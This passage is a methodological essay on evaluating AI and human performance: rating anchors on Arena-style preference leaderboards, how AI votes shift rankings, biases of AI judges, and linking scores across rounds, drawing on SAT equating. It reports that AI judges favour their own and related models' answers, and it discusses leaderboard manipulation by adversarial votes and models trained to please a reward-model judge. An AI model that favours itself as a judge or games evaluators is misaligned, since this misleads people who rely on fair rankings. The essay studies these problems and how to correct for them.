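A program fits the Bradley–Terry model by finding the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. LMSYS, the research group that founded Arena, at first used a simpler method that adjusted two ratings after every vote, so the result depended on the order of the votes. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) announced the switch to Bradley–Terry, which gave more stable ratings and better confidence intervals. Systems that were never compared directly are linked through shared opponents, as on Metaculus's model leaderboard, so biased votes on one pair can move the ratings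 of other systems.

### Changing the pinned model and changing the raters

The formula uses only differences between ratings, so the zero point is as arbitrary as Metaculus's choice of GPT-4o. To publish ratings, the evaluator has to fix either one model's rating or the average across all models.

Suppose people prefer A to B 45% of the time, which puts A 35 points below B. If the evaluator sets B's rating at 1,000, A gets 965. If the evaluator sets A's at 1,000 instead, B gets 1,035, though the votes and the gap are the same.

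Keeping the average rating at 1,000 causes a different problem. Model A is then rated 982.5 and model B 1,017.5. If a new model enters 100 points above B, A and B each lose about 39 points to maintain the average, although voters like them as much as before.

New raters can change the gap itself. If AI judges replace all the human raters and prefer A 70% of the time, the gap becomes +147. Neither model has changed, but A seems to improve from 965 to 1,147 if B's rating is pinned, or B seems to decline from 1,035 to 853 if A's is pinned.

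A copy of Arena's text leaderboard on AITNT News lists Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from 2023, at 1114 ± 0.0, while the other models shown have margins of about 6 to 19 points. The zero margin suggests that Arena fixes this model's rating as an anchor, because a fixed rating has no sampling error. Arena's evaluation policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 2026), doesn't name an anchor.

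Arena is more open about the anchor in Agent Arena, its ranking of systems that carry out multi-step tasks. According to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*, a third-party copy of Arena's announcements, Arena now anchors those scores to a set of established models across releases. Arena dates the change to 18 November 2026. Several models make a safer anchor than one, because a developer may withdraw or alter any single model.

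### When AI votes reverse a ranking

If AI casts a share s of the votes on A and B, the measured preference for A is

(1 − s) × 45% + s × 70%.

| AI share of votes | Votes for A | Elo gap, A minus B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45% | −35 |
| 10% | 47.5% | −17 |
| 20% | 50% | 0 |
| 30% | 52.5% | +17 |
| 50% | 57.5% | +53 |
| 100% | 70% | +147 |

The two models tie when AI casts 20% of the votes. Beyond that, A ranks first although people still prefer B.

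Collecting more votes doesn't remove the bias that AI raters introduce. With 100,000 votes, 30% of them from AI, the gap is +17 with a margin of about two points. That estimate is accurate for the mixture of raters but far from the −35 that people alone would produce.

AI votes can more easily reverse the ranking of two models when their ratings are close. If human votes put B five Elo points ahead of A, people choose A 49.3% of the time. If AI judges choose A 70% of the time, A overtakes B once they cast 3.5% of the votes. But if AI judges had the same preferences as people, their share of the votes would not affect the ranking. The evaluator therefore needs to know both the AI share and how AI judges vote on the two models.

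With both figures, the evaluator can work backwards:

human preference = (measured preference − s × AI preference) / (1 − s).

If 52.5% of all ratings favor model A, AI raters supply 30% of the ratings, and those raters favor A 70% of the time, then the human preference for A is (0.525 − 0.3 × 0.7) / 0.7 = 45%. An evaluator who wrongly put the AI share at 10% would get 50.6% and rank A first. The detectors available for online crowds are often too unreliable for a correction this sensitive to the AI share.

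### How few votes can matter

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change a leaderboard. In a dataset of 57,477 human votes from Chatbot Arena, removing two changed the top model from one version of GPT-4 to another. In a set of 49,938 comparisons judged by a language model, changing the top model required removing nine.

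The two votes were the most influential in the data, and the top two models were almost tied. Two random votes would rarely have changed the ranking, but the result shows that first place can depend on almost no evidence. On another benchmark, it took removing 92 of 3,355 votes (2.7%) to change the leader from GPT-4 to Claude-v1. Arena now publishes a range of possible ranks for each model, derived from the confidence intervals. The ranges help readers recognise near-ties, but the intervals don't account for a change in who votes.

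Bad votes can also move a model several places in the rankings. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) distinguishes voters who don't care, voters who want a particular model to win, and voters whose choices on open-ended requests are matters of taste. It found that a model could move by up to five places if 10% of votes came from careless or malicious voters. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang et al., 2025) estimated from an offline simulation that an attacker could alter the rankings with roughly a thousand votes if the site lacked adequate defences.

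Arena may list a new model after as few as 1,000 votes, so its total of 82 million votes doesn't protect that model's rating from AI votes. With 1,000 votes, sampling error alone gives a margin of around 20 Elo points, and AI could reach the 20% share in the example with 200 votes.

Developers can also gain from chance by testing several versions in private and releasing the one that scores highest. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), which examined two million Arena votes on 243 models, argues that such testing favoured a few large companies. Arena replied that the boost is only about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and disappears as new votes arrive. That size is plausible, because each score would have a standard error of about six points, and the highest of 50 equally good versions would exceed its true value by about 14 on average. New votes correct for this luck, but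 not for the advantage of a model trained to appeal to whoever is voting.

### What Arena checks

Huang and colleagues list Arena's defences as bot protection, detection of malicious users and limits on how fast anyone can vote, and they say another bot check and logins were being added. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, on 17 September 2025 the site began removing votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns. In January 2026 it began applying its filters more consistently, including one for answers that give away a model's identity.

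These checks should catch many scripts and people who vote at random. Like ID checks on survey platforms, they don't stop a real visitor from asking a chatbot how to vote, and such votes may look unusually careful. Arena's evaluation policy doesn't discuss AI-assisted voters.

Arena can correct a bias once it knows which votes are affected. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of ordinary chats into comparisons between two random models. In these comparisons, voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one used earlier in the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry formula, so that neither bias counts towards a model's rating. An evaluator could add a similar term for votes known to come from AI. But a single term wouldn't be enough if AI judges favoured some models over others, and most AI-assisted votes aren't labelled.

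### Arena's own AI votes

Arena also generates AI votes itself and labels the results. Its AutoEval system, which Arena's *Product Changelog* dates to 30 July 2026, gives new models a provisional score before enough people have voted. Arena trained a reward model on millions of human votes to score answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. The new model answers real visitors' requests. For each request, Arena uses the reward model to compare the new model's answer with another model's and records a fractional vote, such as 0.7 to 0.3. Arena calculates the rating from these votes and the human votes on other models, and updates it when human votes on the new model arrive.

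To test AutoEval, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and applied it to models released later. The resulting ranking correlated with the ranking from live votes at above 0.98. AutoEval picked the better of two models more than 90% of the time when their true gap exceeded 10 points, and every time when it exceeded 15.

This is strong evidence that AutoEval predicts how Arena's voters will vote. A high correlation is easier to get when the models range from weak to excellent, so the results for close pairs are more informative. The test also can't show whether the voters were people using their own judgment. If a fifth of the training votes came from chatbots, the reward model would learn to predict the mixture of human and chatbot votes, and the live votes would appear to confirm its accuracy.

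Another risk is that developers will train their models to score well with the judge. In October 2026, Arena reported that training on five million of its votes had raised the image model FLUX.2-dev to second place on its live leaderboard. If a developer trained a system to get high scores from the same reward model that later rated it, the system's AutoEval score could rise faster than people's liking for it.

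Agent Arena bases many of its scores on what happened during a task rather than on votes. On 12 October 2026, Arena replaced simple rules for detecting failed computer commands with a language model and changed how it turned failures into a score. Many models' results shifted, although the models hadn't changed.

### When a benchmark outgrows its reference model

Automatic benchmarks can replace voters with an AI judge. AlpacaEval gives a model 805 instructions, and the judge compares each answer with one from a reference model. The score is the share of comparisons the model wins, so the reference model's own score is in effect fixed at 50%.

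AlpacaEval first used text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, as its reference. On the original leaderboard, win rates against it were 95% for GPT-4, 93% for Llama 2 Chat 70B and 91% for Claude 2. AlpacaEval 2.0 used GPT-4 Turbo as both the reference and the judge.

| Model | Win rate against text-davinci-003 | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95% | 24% |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 93% | 14% |
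| Claude 2 | 91% | 17% |

None of these models became worse. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the new reference alone would lower every win rate but keep the order, because it changes every model's rating gap with the reference by the same number of points. Yet Llama 2 and Claude 2 swapped places. The new judge may have had different preferences, the small initial difference between the two models may have been due to chance, or a single rating may not describe these models well. The published scores don't show which explanation is right, because AlpacaEval changed the judge and the reference together.

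Changing the reference made sense because win rates barely distinguish between models near the top of the scale. An increase from 50% to 51% is a gain of seven Elo points, while an increase from 95% to 96% is a gain of 41. With 805 instructions, a score's standard error is about 12 Elo points at a 50% win rate and 28 at 95%.

Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of 500 difficult requests, originally used a GPT-4 version from March 2023 as its reference. In the copy published as Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto*, OpenAI's o1-mini has the highest average score of 72 models, 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1, and GPT-4o has 0.67. The second version of Arena-Hard, released in 2025, introduced new requests and new judges and made o3-mini the reference for its main set. A score of 50% therefore used to mean that a model was about as good as the 2023 GPT-4, and now means that it is about as good as o3-mini. A benchmark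 that has to replace its reference should compare a few models with both the old and new references, using the same judge and requests, so that readers can see how the change affects scores.

### What AI judges prefer

In its guidance on auditing AI judges, Google warns that they may favour longer answers, react to the order of the options and give too much weight to grammar or formatting (reported in Lagonsin, 2026, *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*).

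A preprint from Microsoft and Yonsei University measured how often changes in presentation reversed a judge's choice. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026) gives an average reversal rate of 28.6% across five features of presentation. GPT-4o reversed its choice in 39.4% of cases when an answer was rewritten as a comprehensive list. GPT-4o is an old model, so its figure shouldn't be applied to current judges without a new test.

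Presentation can sway people too. Surge AI examined 500 votes from the Arena leaderboard, disagreed with 52% of them, and complained that voters reward headings, bullet points and emojis over accuracy. The company sells data labelled by people it selects, so it has an interest in making public votes look bad. Its disagreement could also partly reflect different tastes. Still, an evaluator can't assume that votes by unaided people measure accuracy.

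Language models used as judges may favour their own answers, which is a more serious problem for a ranking. On 30 September 2026, Arena reported that these judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. If this is a relative increase, a model would choose its own answers about 77% of the time when people choose them 45% of the time, a higher share than in the example above.

Researchers disagree about how much of this self-preference is favouritism. A model might prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used tasks with checkable answers and found that much of strong models' self-preference was justified. But when strong models got a question wrong, they were especially likely to favour their own answer.

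A judge's apparent self-preference could be incompetence, because a judge that can't solve a problem may pick a wrong answer whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared how often judges chose their own wrong answers with how often they chose wrong answers from other models. Across 37,448 queries, only 51% of the apparent cases of self-preference remained statistically significant.

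Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used expert human ratings of more than 5,000 answers to account for quality. Some of the nine AI judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, still overrated their own answers and those of related models. The bias towards related models varies between tasks. In *Agent Island*, 49 models played 999 games in which players voted for a winner in the final round, and models were 8.3 percentage points more likely to support a finalist from their own provider. In an otherwise even two-way vote, that would amount to a 58-point Elo advantage. By contrast, Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, found that judges favoured stories from their own model family only slightly.

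The difference between AI and human votes matters for a human-preference ranking whatever its cause, although the remedy depends on the cause. Barring models from judging their own company's systems would reduce favouritism but wouldn't help with a judge that can't identify the correct answer.

### AI-assisted peer review

AI can also shift scores that a person remains formally responsible for. In *The AI Review Lottery*, Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) used the detector GPTZero to estimate that reviewers had AI help with at least 15.8% of the reviews for ICLR 2024, a large machine-learning conference.

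The study then compared AI-assisted and human reviews of the same paper, which controls for differences in paper quality. When the two scores differed, the AI-assisted one was higher 53.4% of the time (p = 0.002), equivalent to a gap of 24 Elo points. The study also matched papers near the acceptance threshold that had received an AI-assisted review with similar papers that had not. Those with an AI-assisted review were 4.9 percentage points more likely to be accepted (p = 0.024).

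The reviewers chose whether to use AI, so generous or hurried reviewers may have used it more often. The detector also misses some AI-assisted reviews. The study is therefore better evidence that AI-assisted reviews differ from other reviews than that AI caused the difference. Either way, a conference that compares this year's average score with the average from before ChatGPT may be measuring a change in how reviewers work.

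### Keeping human and AI ratings apart

With AI judges, AutoEval can rank a new model in under an hour instead of days, and it can focus on subjects that few visitors ask about. An evaluator can also save a judge's exact version and instructions and rerun it on old answers, which isn't possible with past visitors. Such a judge applies the same standard to every model, though that standard may be poor. AI judges are most useful for finding large differences, screening early versions and choosing which pairs humans should review.

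The simplest safeguard is to publish separate ratings from human and AI votes. In the example, a reader would see from the ratings of −35 and +147 that people and AI judges disagree, which a combined rating of +17 would hide. Both sets of ratings should use the same pinned models, but the evaluator shouldn't assume that a rating gap means the same thing in both.

Separate ratings require a reliable source of human votes, which an open website can't guarantee. A verified human panel can provide them on a smaller scale. To have an 80% chance of detecting that people prefer A only 45% of the time, the evaluator needs about 780 votes on that pair. For two models five rating points apart, the number is about 38,000. A panel can reveal the large distortions that AI judges may cause, but the evaluator will usually have to report close rivals as tied. If verified votes are scarce, the evaluator can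 use them to correct a larger set of AI votes, as prediction-powered inference does for labels.

The evaluator can also save some pairs of answers and show them to voters again at regular intervals. Because the answers stay the same, a change in the votes can't come from the models. Detecting a shift in vote share from 45% to 50% with 80% probability takes about 1,560 votes in each round. The evaluator can spread these votes over many pairs when looking for an average shift in the same direction.

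Votes on the saved pairs might also shift because people's tastes change. An answer that impressed them in 2024 may look dated in 2026. The verified panel should therefore judge the same pairs. If its votes shift with the public's, tastes have probably changed. If only the public's votes shift, the evaluator should suspect AI use or some other change in who is voting, and shouldn't treat new ratings as comparable with old ones until the cause is clear.

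## Linking old scores to new ones and renewing the human baseline

Saved pairs of answers can show that a preference site's voters have changed, but they don't by themselves put the old and new ratings on one scale. Linking converts scores from one round or population to the scale of another. It relies on anchors, which are participants or items that the evaluator keeps unchanged from round to round.

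### Converting a score with anchor bots

Suppose a forecasting site enters the same five bots as anchors in two yearly tournaments. Their peer scores average +4 in the first and −9 in the second. If the bots are as good as before, the field has improved by 13 points. A new bot that scores −2 in the second tournament would therefore have scored about −2 + 13 = +11 in the first.

But the anchors may have got worse. If they lost three points because their knowledge is out of date, the field improved by only ten points and the newcomer's converted score is +8. The two averages fit both explanations equally well. An evaluator who can't measure how much the anchors have declined should publish the range from +8 to +11.

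The number of anchors also matters. Suppose the five bots' scores changed by −17, −15, −13, −11 and −9. The average change is −13, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±3.9. The newcomer's converted score could therefore be from +7 to +15, before counting the uncertainty in its own result. The true range is probably wider, because the anchors all answered the same questions and may share mistakes.

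Adding a constant works for peer scores because they are differences between log scores. It doesn't work for ranks, since ten places can mean a large difference in skill at the top of a table and almost none in the middle.

A constant also assumes that scores are equally spread out in both rounds. Test developers can adjust for the spread with a formula that Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, explains:

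old-scale score = old mean + (new score − new mean) × (old standard deviation / new standard deviation).

If the anchors' scores were 1.5 times as spread out in the second tournament, the newcomer's seven-point lead would equal 4.7 points on the old scale, and its converted score would be +8.7 instead of +11. Five anchors give only a rough estimate of the spread, so adding a constant is safer than rescaling unless the spread has clearly changed.

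### How exam boards solve the same problem

A student who scores higher than another may know more or may have taken an easier version of the test (Kolen, 1988). Exam boards adjust for differences in difficulty by equating, the strictest form of linking, which aims to make scores from two versions interchangeable.

The simplest way to link scores from two versions of a test is to have the same people take both. Another is to assign the versions at random to two large groups, so that any difference in average scores reflects the versions. When different groups take the test on different dates, exam boards include some of the same questions in both versions. If this year's students score five points lower than last year's on the whole test but equally well on the shared questions, this year's version was probably about five points harder. The *equate Package Vignette*, a guide to software for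 these calculations, states that this method assumes the shared questions account for every difference in ability between the groups.

In forecasting, nobody can reuse a question once the outcome is known, so the anchors have to be participants. Participants are weaker anchors than printed questions because they can change between rounds, for example by learning, forgetting or getting a better search engine.

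Moses lists six requirements for equating two versions of a test. The versions must measure the same thing, under the same conditions, with equally high reliability. Test takers at any level of ability should have no reason to prefer one version. The conversion should be the same whichever group the exam board uses to calculate it, and converting a score to the other scale and back should return the original score. Moses adds that real tests are unlikely to meet all six perfectly.

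Metaculus's comparisons of bots with its Pro Forecasters don't meet the second requirement. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, Metaculus shortened the bots' time for each question from two hours to 90 minutes and lengthened the Pros' time from two days to three. The share of multiple-choice questions in the bot tournament also fell from 21% to 13%. An evaluator can test how much such changes matter by calculating the shift separately for each type of question, and again with anchors from different companies. If the results differ, a single conversion for all scores would be misleading.

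The last requirement rules out using regression to convert old scores to new ones. Suppose scores in two rounds have an average of 0, the same spread and a correlation of 0.6. Regression predicts that someone who scored +20 in the first round will score +12 in the second, but it estimates that someone who scored +12 in the second scored only +7.2 in the first. Both predictions are sensible, because very high scores are usually due partly to luck. But if evaluators used them as conversions, they would move every good forecaster's score closer to the average each time they linked another round.

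### Fifty years on one SAT scale

From 1926 to 1939, the administrators of the SAT, a US college admissions test, set the average score to 500 for each new group of students, according to *The Recentering of SAT Scales and Its Effects on Score Distributions* (Dorans, 2002). A score of 500 therefore meant "average for this group", much as a peer score of zero does on Metaculus. Once students could take the test in either April or June, this method was unfair to those who took it with the stronger group.

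In 1940, the administrators began using shared questions to link scores from the two test dates. They then linked every later verbal test to the scale set by the 10,654 students who took the test in April 1941. The mathematics scale dates from 1942. Linking made scores comparable over time, but the averages gradually fell from 500 as many more kinds of students applied to college. By 1990, the average was about 425 for verbal and 475 for mathematics.

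That caused two problems. First, many people still thought 500 was average in both subjects, so a student with 450 in each appeared equally good at both but was above average in verbal and below average in mathematics. Second, the verbal scale had a gap at the top. A perfect paper often corresponded to only 760 to 780 points, but the rules awarded it 800, so leaving one of 85 questions blank could lower a student's score by 30 to 40 points.

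In April 1995, the College Board replaced the SAT's 1941 reference group with 1,052,000 students who were due to finish school in 1990, and reset the average verbal and mathematics scores to 500. Students' order within each subject didn't change, but comparisons between subjects did. The median white student had scored 50 points higher in mathematics than in verbal on the old scales, but scored ten points higher in verbal on the new ones. Changing the comparison population could likewise reverse a claim that a model is "better at politics than at economics" if the claim is based on the model's percentile in each subject.

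The College Board planned tables for converting between old and new SAT scores so that researchers could keep following trends (Education Week, 1994), and it eventually published 13. Averages needed separate tables because the conversions weren't linear, so converting a school's average score gives a different result from averaging its students' converted scores. The new scores carried an "R" until 2001 because they used the same 200 to 800 range as the old ones. Some specialists had wanted a different range to prevent confusion. Critics still accused the College Board of making the test easier, and Education Week (1996) noted that resetting the averages obscured the earlier record of verbal scores.

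Publishers of IQ tests set the average score to 100 in a sample of the population, but for much of the twentieth century each generation did better on the same questions, by roughly three points a decade in the United States. An average person would therefore have scored about 106 on a test with 20-year-old norms. Researchers discovered this by giving the same people an old test and a new one. A human baseline for AI can also go out of date if people get better at the task.

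### How different anchors drift

| Anchor | What can change | Effect on a newcomer's converted score |
|---|---|---|
| AI model | Its knowledge ages | Too high |
| AI model | Its developer improves it, or it gets a better news source | Too low |
| Repeated items | The answers get into newer models' training data | Too high |
| Returning people | They gain practice or better tools | Too low |

Metaculus's GPT-4o bot has been subject to the first two kinds of drift at once. OpenAI made slight changes to the model, and Metaculus edited the prompt in early 2025. In late 2024, Metaculus also switched its bots' news source from Perplexity to AskNews, which it believed improved them. The switch would have made the field's improvement look smaller, while the model's ageing knowledge would have made it look larger. Metaculus also reports the bot's first finish inconsistently, as third in one post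 and fourth in another. An evaluator should therefore archive every forecast an anchor makes, along with the prompt and the articles it received.

Storing a copy of an openly available model prevents its developer from altering or withdrawing it, but the model's knowledge still goes out of date. A bot that always answers 50% wouldn't have this problem, but it would make a bad anchor because its peer score depends heavily on the questions. When outcomes are nearly certain, everyone else beats it easily, and when they are close to coin flips, hardly anyone does.

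It is better to replace anchors regularly, after running the old and new ones side by side for at least one round. Metaculus's one-year limit on models' forecasts is reasonable for anchors too. Each replacement adds some error. If each yearly link has an independent standard error of 1.4 points, four links have a combined standard error of 2.8 points. Errors from ageing anchors accumulate faster because they are always in the same direction. If each year's anchors lose three points before the evaluator replaces them, the scale will be off by 12 points after four years.

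Repeated items work well for annotation, preference votes and puzzles, where the evaluator can keep them secret. To check for leaks, the evaluator can write fresh items of the same kind and have a verified human panel answer both sets. If people find the two sets equally hard but new models do much better on the old one, the old items have probably leaked.

When people return from earlier rounds, the evaluator can also recruit some new members in the same way each round and compare the two groups on the same questions. If the returning members score four points higher, practice may explain the difference, but the people who came back may also have been keener or more skilled from the start. Comparing the returning members' first-round scores with those of the people who left helps to separate the two explanations.

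### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Anchors are also essential to item response models, which estimate how able the participants are and how hard the questions are at the same time. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the probability p of a correct answer is given by

ln(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty.

Someone with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of answering a question of difficulty 0 correctly, and a 27% chance if the difficulty is 2. A program searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit everyone's answers. A person who gets half of a hard set right may therefore receive a higher ability estimate than someone who gets most of an easy set right.

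Forecasts are probabilities, not right or wrong answers, so Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues, in *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments*, adapted the method. They took the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened, stretched it onto a scale without upper or lower limits, and modelled the result as

easiness of the question on that day + weight × ability + noise.

Questions usually become easier as the outcome approaches, so the model penalizes early errors less. It also gives more weight to questions that separate good forecasters from bad ones. ForecastBench's difficulty adjustment is simpler and weights all questions equally.

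Merkle and colleagues tested their model on 241 people who had answered nearly all of 133 questions in a geopolitical forecasting tournament between 2011 and 2013. When they hid 30% of the forecasts and had the model predict them, it explained 43% of the variation. A model based only on the question explained about 15%, and one based only on the forecaster explained about 5%. Forecasts depended more on the question than on the forecaster, which is why comparing raw scores on different questions is risky.

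The model also gave stable estimates from fewer forecasts. Merkle and colleagues estimated each person's ability from ten randomly chosen forecasts, then again from 66 of that person's other forecasts. The correlation between the two estimates was 0.73 for the model, 0.59 for Brier scores adjusted for each question's average and spread, and 0.48 for ordinary Brier scores. But they compared each measure only with itself, so these correlations show that the model's estimates are more consistent, not that they identify accurate forecasters better.

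The model has a serious weakness when used to judge bots, because it penalises confident mistakes only lightly. Merkle and colleagues found that it favoured people who took risks, while the Brier score favoured cautious ones. Forecasting bots are often overconfident, so an evaluator could use the model to estimate how hard the questions were but should still rank bots by a proper score.

An item response model can't link two rounds that share no participants or questions. If every ability and difficulty in the second round were one point higher, the Rasch model would predict the same answers, so the data can't show whether the participants improved or the questions became easier. A participant used as an anchor can resolve this only if its ability hasn't changed. That assumption can fail as models age, both here and on ForecastBench.

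### How many questions a new human round needs

Anchors can keep an old human score usable for a while, but only new human answers can show how well people perform now. A new round must be large enough to detect a difference that matters.

The near-tie of spring 2026 shows how large that is. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a margin of ±3.6 points on 99 questions, which implies that the score difference between the teams had a standard deviation of about 18 points from one question to the next. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs roughly

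((1.96 + 0.84) × standard deviation / gap)²

questions. For a two-point gap, that is about 650. With 99 questions, Metaculus could reliably detect only a gap of five points or more.

| True gap between people and AI | Questions needed at the spring 2026 standard deviation (18) | Questions needed at the mid-2025 standard deviation (42) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 26 | 140 |
| 5 points | 100 | 550 |
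| 2 points | 650 | 3,500 |
| 1 point | 2,600 | 13,800 |

The right-hand column uses the comparison from the second quarter of 2025, when the margin was ±8.6 points on 93 questions. The two teams' forecasts probably differed more then. Since the standard deviation can more than double from one round to another, an evaluator should estimate it in a pilot and plan for more questions than that estimate requires.

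At Metaculus's rate of about 100 Pro questions in each of three seasons a year, collecting 650 would take more than two years, and both the bots and the Pros' tools would change in the meantime. A single large round gives a clearer answer. The questions should also be unrelated. If they come in pairs whose results correlate at 0.5, 650 questions provide only as much information as 433 independent ones.

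Showing that people and AI are equally good takes slightly more data than finding a difference. To support a claim of parity within two points, the evaluator should show that the confidence interval for the gap, normally a 90% interval, lies entirely between −2 and +2. With a standard deviation of 18, an 80% chance of showing this takes about 700 questions, even if people and AI are exactly equal.

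### Recruiting and supervising a panel

The ARC Prize Foundation has published unusually detailed information about a supervised human panel. The foundation tests AI systems on ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 game-like puzzles without instructions, so players have to work out the rules. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the foundation tested 458 members of the public in 90-minute sessions at a centre in San Francisco. Participants received about $130, plus $5 for every puzzle they solved, and got the same information as the AI systems. Nobody told them that the study had anything to do with AI.

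Each person could try a puzzle only once, because the test measures how quickly someone learns. ARC Prize had already collected data from people playing online, but *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* explains that ARC Prize couldn't use this data for official scoring because someone might have practised anonymously before logging in. A testing centre solves that problem and makes it possible to keep phones and chatbots out of the room.

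If each participant attended one session, the basic payments came to about $60,000. Bonuses, recruitment, staff and rent would be extra. The rate of about $87 an hour gives a rough cost for other panels. If five people each labeled 500 items at a minute per item, the work would take 42 hours and cost about $3,600 in pay. If eight people each forecast 650 questions at ten minutes per forecast, it would take 867 hours and cost about $75,000. Expert forecasters might charge more, and would probably want more than ten minutes.

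Forecasters also need current news, which makes supervision harder. An evaluator could bring them to a centre with computers that open only a fixed collection of articles, and give the AI systems the same collection. This would be a fair test of judgment, but it wouldn't measure people's skill at finding information. If that skill matters, the evaluator could let forecasters search the web on monitored computers that block chatbots and AI-written search summaries.

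A human baseline can be misread even when the panel is well supervised. ARC Prize emphasizes that people can solve 100% of its puzzles, meaning that at least two people solved each one. On the 25 public puzzles, 145 of people's 342 attempts (42%) succeeded. ARC Prize also removed or revised puzzles that were too difficult for people. *momom2's Shortform* objects that the efficiency baseline, the number of moves a good player needs, comes only from people who succeeded. The objection is fair if someone presents a score of 100% as the performance of a typical person, since most attempts failed. It matters less for ARC Prize's narrower claim that untrained people can solve puzzles that AI systems can't.

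ARC Prize later changed this baseline without testing anyone new. It had compared each system's efficiency with that of the second-best person on each level of a puzzle, but one lucky run could set that standard, so it switched to the median person. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%. Together, the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point. A reader who compares scores from before and after the changes would mistake this small increase for progress.

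### Publishing both scores and setting the next date

An evaluator should publish each new result as a score against the current participants and as a converted score on the old scale. In the first example, the newcomer's entry would read "−2 in this year's field, about +8 to +11 on last year's scale". The evaluator should also name the anchors and give their scores in both rounds, so that others can recalculate the conversion if an anchor turns out to have changed. Scores from a new human baseline need a visible label, like the SAT's "R", and the evaluator should run the old and new baselines in parallel for at least one round.

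The evaluator should announce the date of the next human round, its size and the rules on AI use before seeing how the current AI systems perform. Otherwise, the evaluator would be tempted to retest people only when the result looks wrong. The SAT's administrators kept the 1941 reference group for more than 50 years, although a report they commissioned described in 1961 how much the test-taking population had changed. AI systems and people's tools change much faster than that population did. The superforecaster round planned for autumn 2026 comes more than two years after the first, and a yearly round would be safer for any baseline that people cite as current. Dorans recommends replacing a reference group when average scores move far from the middle of the scale, when scores crowd against one end, or when the group is no longer relevant. An evaluator could use these three conditions to justify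 holding the next human round early, but not to justify postponing it.
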